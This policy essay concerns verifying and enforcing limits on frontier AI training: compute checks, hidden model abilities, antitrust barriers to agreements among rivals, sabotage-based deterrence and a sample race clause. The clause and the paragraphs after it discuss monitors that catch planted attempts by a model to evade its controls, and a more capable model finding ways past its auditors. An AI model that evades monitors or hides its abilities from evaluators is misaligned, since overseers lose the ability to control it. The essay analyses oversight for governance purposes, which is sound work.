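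Large training runs are somewhat harder to check. A run of 10²⁶ calculations would keep about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips busy for three months, at a typical 40 per cent of their top speed. An inspector with access to the data centre could confirm that the chips were working and estimate from their records how much training they had done. Training is much harder to distinguish from running models for customers when viewed from outside.

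Even an accurate count of training calculations may not show how capable a model is. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that the company had trained most of this year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, often far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of those models advanced the frontier. California's AI safety law of 2025 used 10²⁶ as the threshold for its main duties, although it also counts later training of the same model. A threshold that looked high when legislators chose it can miss some of the most capable models a year later. This is an argument for measuring perplexity, because a more efficient training method lowers it even if the developer uses no more chips.

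Outside evaluators can already test a finished model for dangerous abilities, and METR has also worked with internal company data. But evaluators can check only what a company gives them, and they may miss abilities the company has deliberately suppressed. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, then try to bring out hidden abilities by training the model a little further. That would require much deeper access than most companies give outsiders.

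Nobody can reliably verify algorithmic progress, because a better training method may be a few pages of code or an idea in one researcher's head. An inspector who finds fewer chips in use cannot tell whether the company has slowed down or found a way to get more out of each chip. A rule against new methods would also be hard to write, because the same research can make a model cheaper to run, easier to monitor or more powerful.

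Secret work is nearly as difficult a problem. Anthropic's loss curve includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November. 机器之心 describes the November model as a clear improvement on the best public Claude model. Outsiders know how it scored because Kaplan chose to publish the chart. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered the November model. Slow detection also makes any promise harder to keep.

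Reinforcement learning has all of these problems. Much of the work consists of running a model many times and recording which attempts succeed, and this looks very much like running the model for customers. A company can also spread the work across data centres more easily than it can with pretraining. A limit on pretraining alone would therefore push companies towards the kind of training that outsiders find hardest to detect.

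### The law on agreements among rivals

American antitrust law is another obstacle, because it prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to hold back their next models for six months, a court could treat this as an agreement to limit output, whatever their reasons. In 1978, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the claim that competition itself was harmful.

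The government has also acted against rivals that slowed a technology down together. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled without admitting guilt. The carmakers' restraint saved them money and harmed the public, which shows why such agreements are legally suspect. A court would have to decide whether an agreement among AI developers was any different.

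Companies take much less legal risk by agreeing on testing standards than by agreeing to a delay, because courts usually weigh the benefits of such standards against any harm to competition. Meetings to set safety standards, as in the White House accord, are probably lawful if the companies do not discuss prices or release dates. If they went further, the president's approval would not protect them, because only a law can grant an exemption. The Justice Department might choose not to sue, but state governments and private companies still could.

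A company can lawfully decide to slow down by itself, which may be why Kaplan says developers could adopt Pachocki's limits "individually". But a company acting alone has the least reason to hold back. "I will stop if you stop" is a more sensible promise in an assurance game, but it also looks much more like an agreement between competitors. Congress could solve this by exempting agreements from antitrust law if they meet stated safety conditions and a public authority supervises them, or by imposing the limit itself.

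### Deterrence instead of a promise

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a way to restrain a race between states that does not rely on promises. It argues that a state trying to gain a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on a training run, and could bomb the data centres as a last resort. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If every state expects such sabotage, none has much reason to try for a monopoly.

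The threat is attractive because it provides a penalty without a treaty or a court. The main objection is that it still needs a threshold and a way to detect when someone crosses it. In nuclear deterrence, a state retaliates against an attack that everyone can see. Under this scheme, it would have to strike before the danger appeared, based on an estimate of how close its rival was to superintelligence.

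Mistakes would be common unless that estimate was very good. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in any year that a rival is making a bid for superintelligence. The state's spies detect a bid 80 per cent of the time, but raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of years without one. Only about 30 per cent of their alarms would then be correct. A state that attacked after every alarm would usually hit a rival that was not making a bid, and might start a war.

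Defenders can reply that states will consider sabotage anyway, so it is better to discuss the rules in advance. They can also reasonably hope that fear of an attack would persuade a state to admit inspectors and prove that its data centres are harmless. But the state would then be relying on verification, and inspectors would be as useful for checking a promise as for supporting a threat. Sabotage also works poorly against algorithmic progress, because an attack cannot remove ideas that a rival already has.

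### A race clause with all five elements

It is possible to write a clause that answers all five questions without making it much longer than the Beijing principle. The numbers in this example are only illustrations, and companies would argue about every one of them:

> Each company that controls computing power equal to 100,000 H100 chips will stop training any model, and stop using it for AI research, once the model can complete half of a secret set of research tasks that would each take a skilled researcher a week. The company may resume when an outside auditor confirms that its monitors catch at least 99 per cent of planted attempts to evade its controls. The auditor will inspect the company's chips, training records and unreleased models every month and tell the other companies and their governments within ten days whether the company has complied. A company that breaks this rule will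 forfeit a deposit of 1 per cent of its yearly revenue, and the others may suspend their own restraint until it complies.

The clause identifies companies by their chips because an inspector can count them. It measures the finished model on a set of tasks, so a developer could not avoid the limit by moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning. It also covers a model's use inside the company, where a system that does AI research could speed up progress without being released. The deposit turns a pledge into a contract that a court or arbitrator can enforce.

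| Element | What it would cost the signatories |
|---|---|
| Who is bound | Large companies accept a duty that a rival with 90,000 chips escapes |
| Conduct | Weeks or months of delay, with expensive chips idle or on other work |
| Threshold | The leader stops first and lets its rivals catch up |
| Checking | Outsiders see trade secrets, and staff spend time helping them |
| Breach | The deposit, and the risk that rivals resume first |

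Many of these burdens would fall on the leading company, which may be the least willing to sign. A higher threshold would make signing easier, since no one would have to stop soon, but it would be of little use if models became dangerous before reaching it. The best time to negotiate is probably while the companies do not know which of them will reach the threshold first, because each would be choosing a rule that might either restrain it or protect it.

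Confirming the safeguards would also take considerable work. To be 95 per cent confident that a company's monitors miss fewer than one attempt in a hundred, an auditor would have to plant about 300 attempts, and the monitors would have to catch every one. The result would apply only to the kinds of attempts the auditor had thought of. A model more capable than its auditor might find others, so the clause would reduce the risk of losing control but not remove it.

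The auditor tells rivals whether a company complied, but not how well its model scored. This is partly to protect trade secrets, since Pachocki acknowledged that even publishing perplexity gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. It is also meant to avoid encouraging a race, because a company that learns its rival is just ahead may be tempted to cut corners. The companies would have to trust the auditor, so it should not depend on any one of them for its income.

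The deposit would probably not deter a determined cheat. A company with yearly revenue of $50 billion would risk $500 million, which is small if it expects a lead of a few months to bring in several billion. The greater threat to the company is that its rivals would be free to resume, but if they did, they would restart the race that the clause was meant to prevent. The companies could limit this by letting each rival exceed the threshold only as far as the offender had, and only until the auditor confirmed that the offender had stopped.
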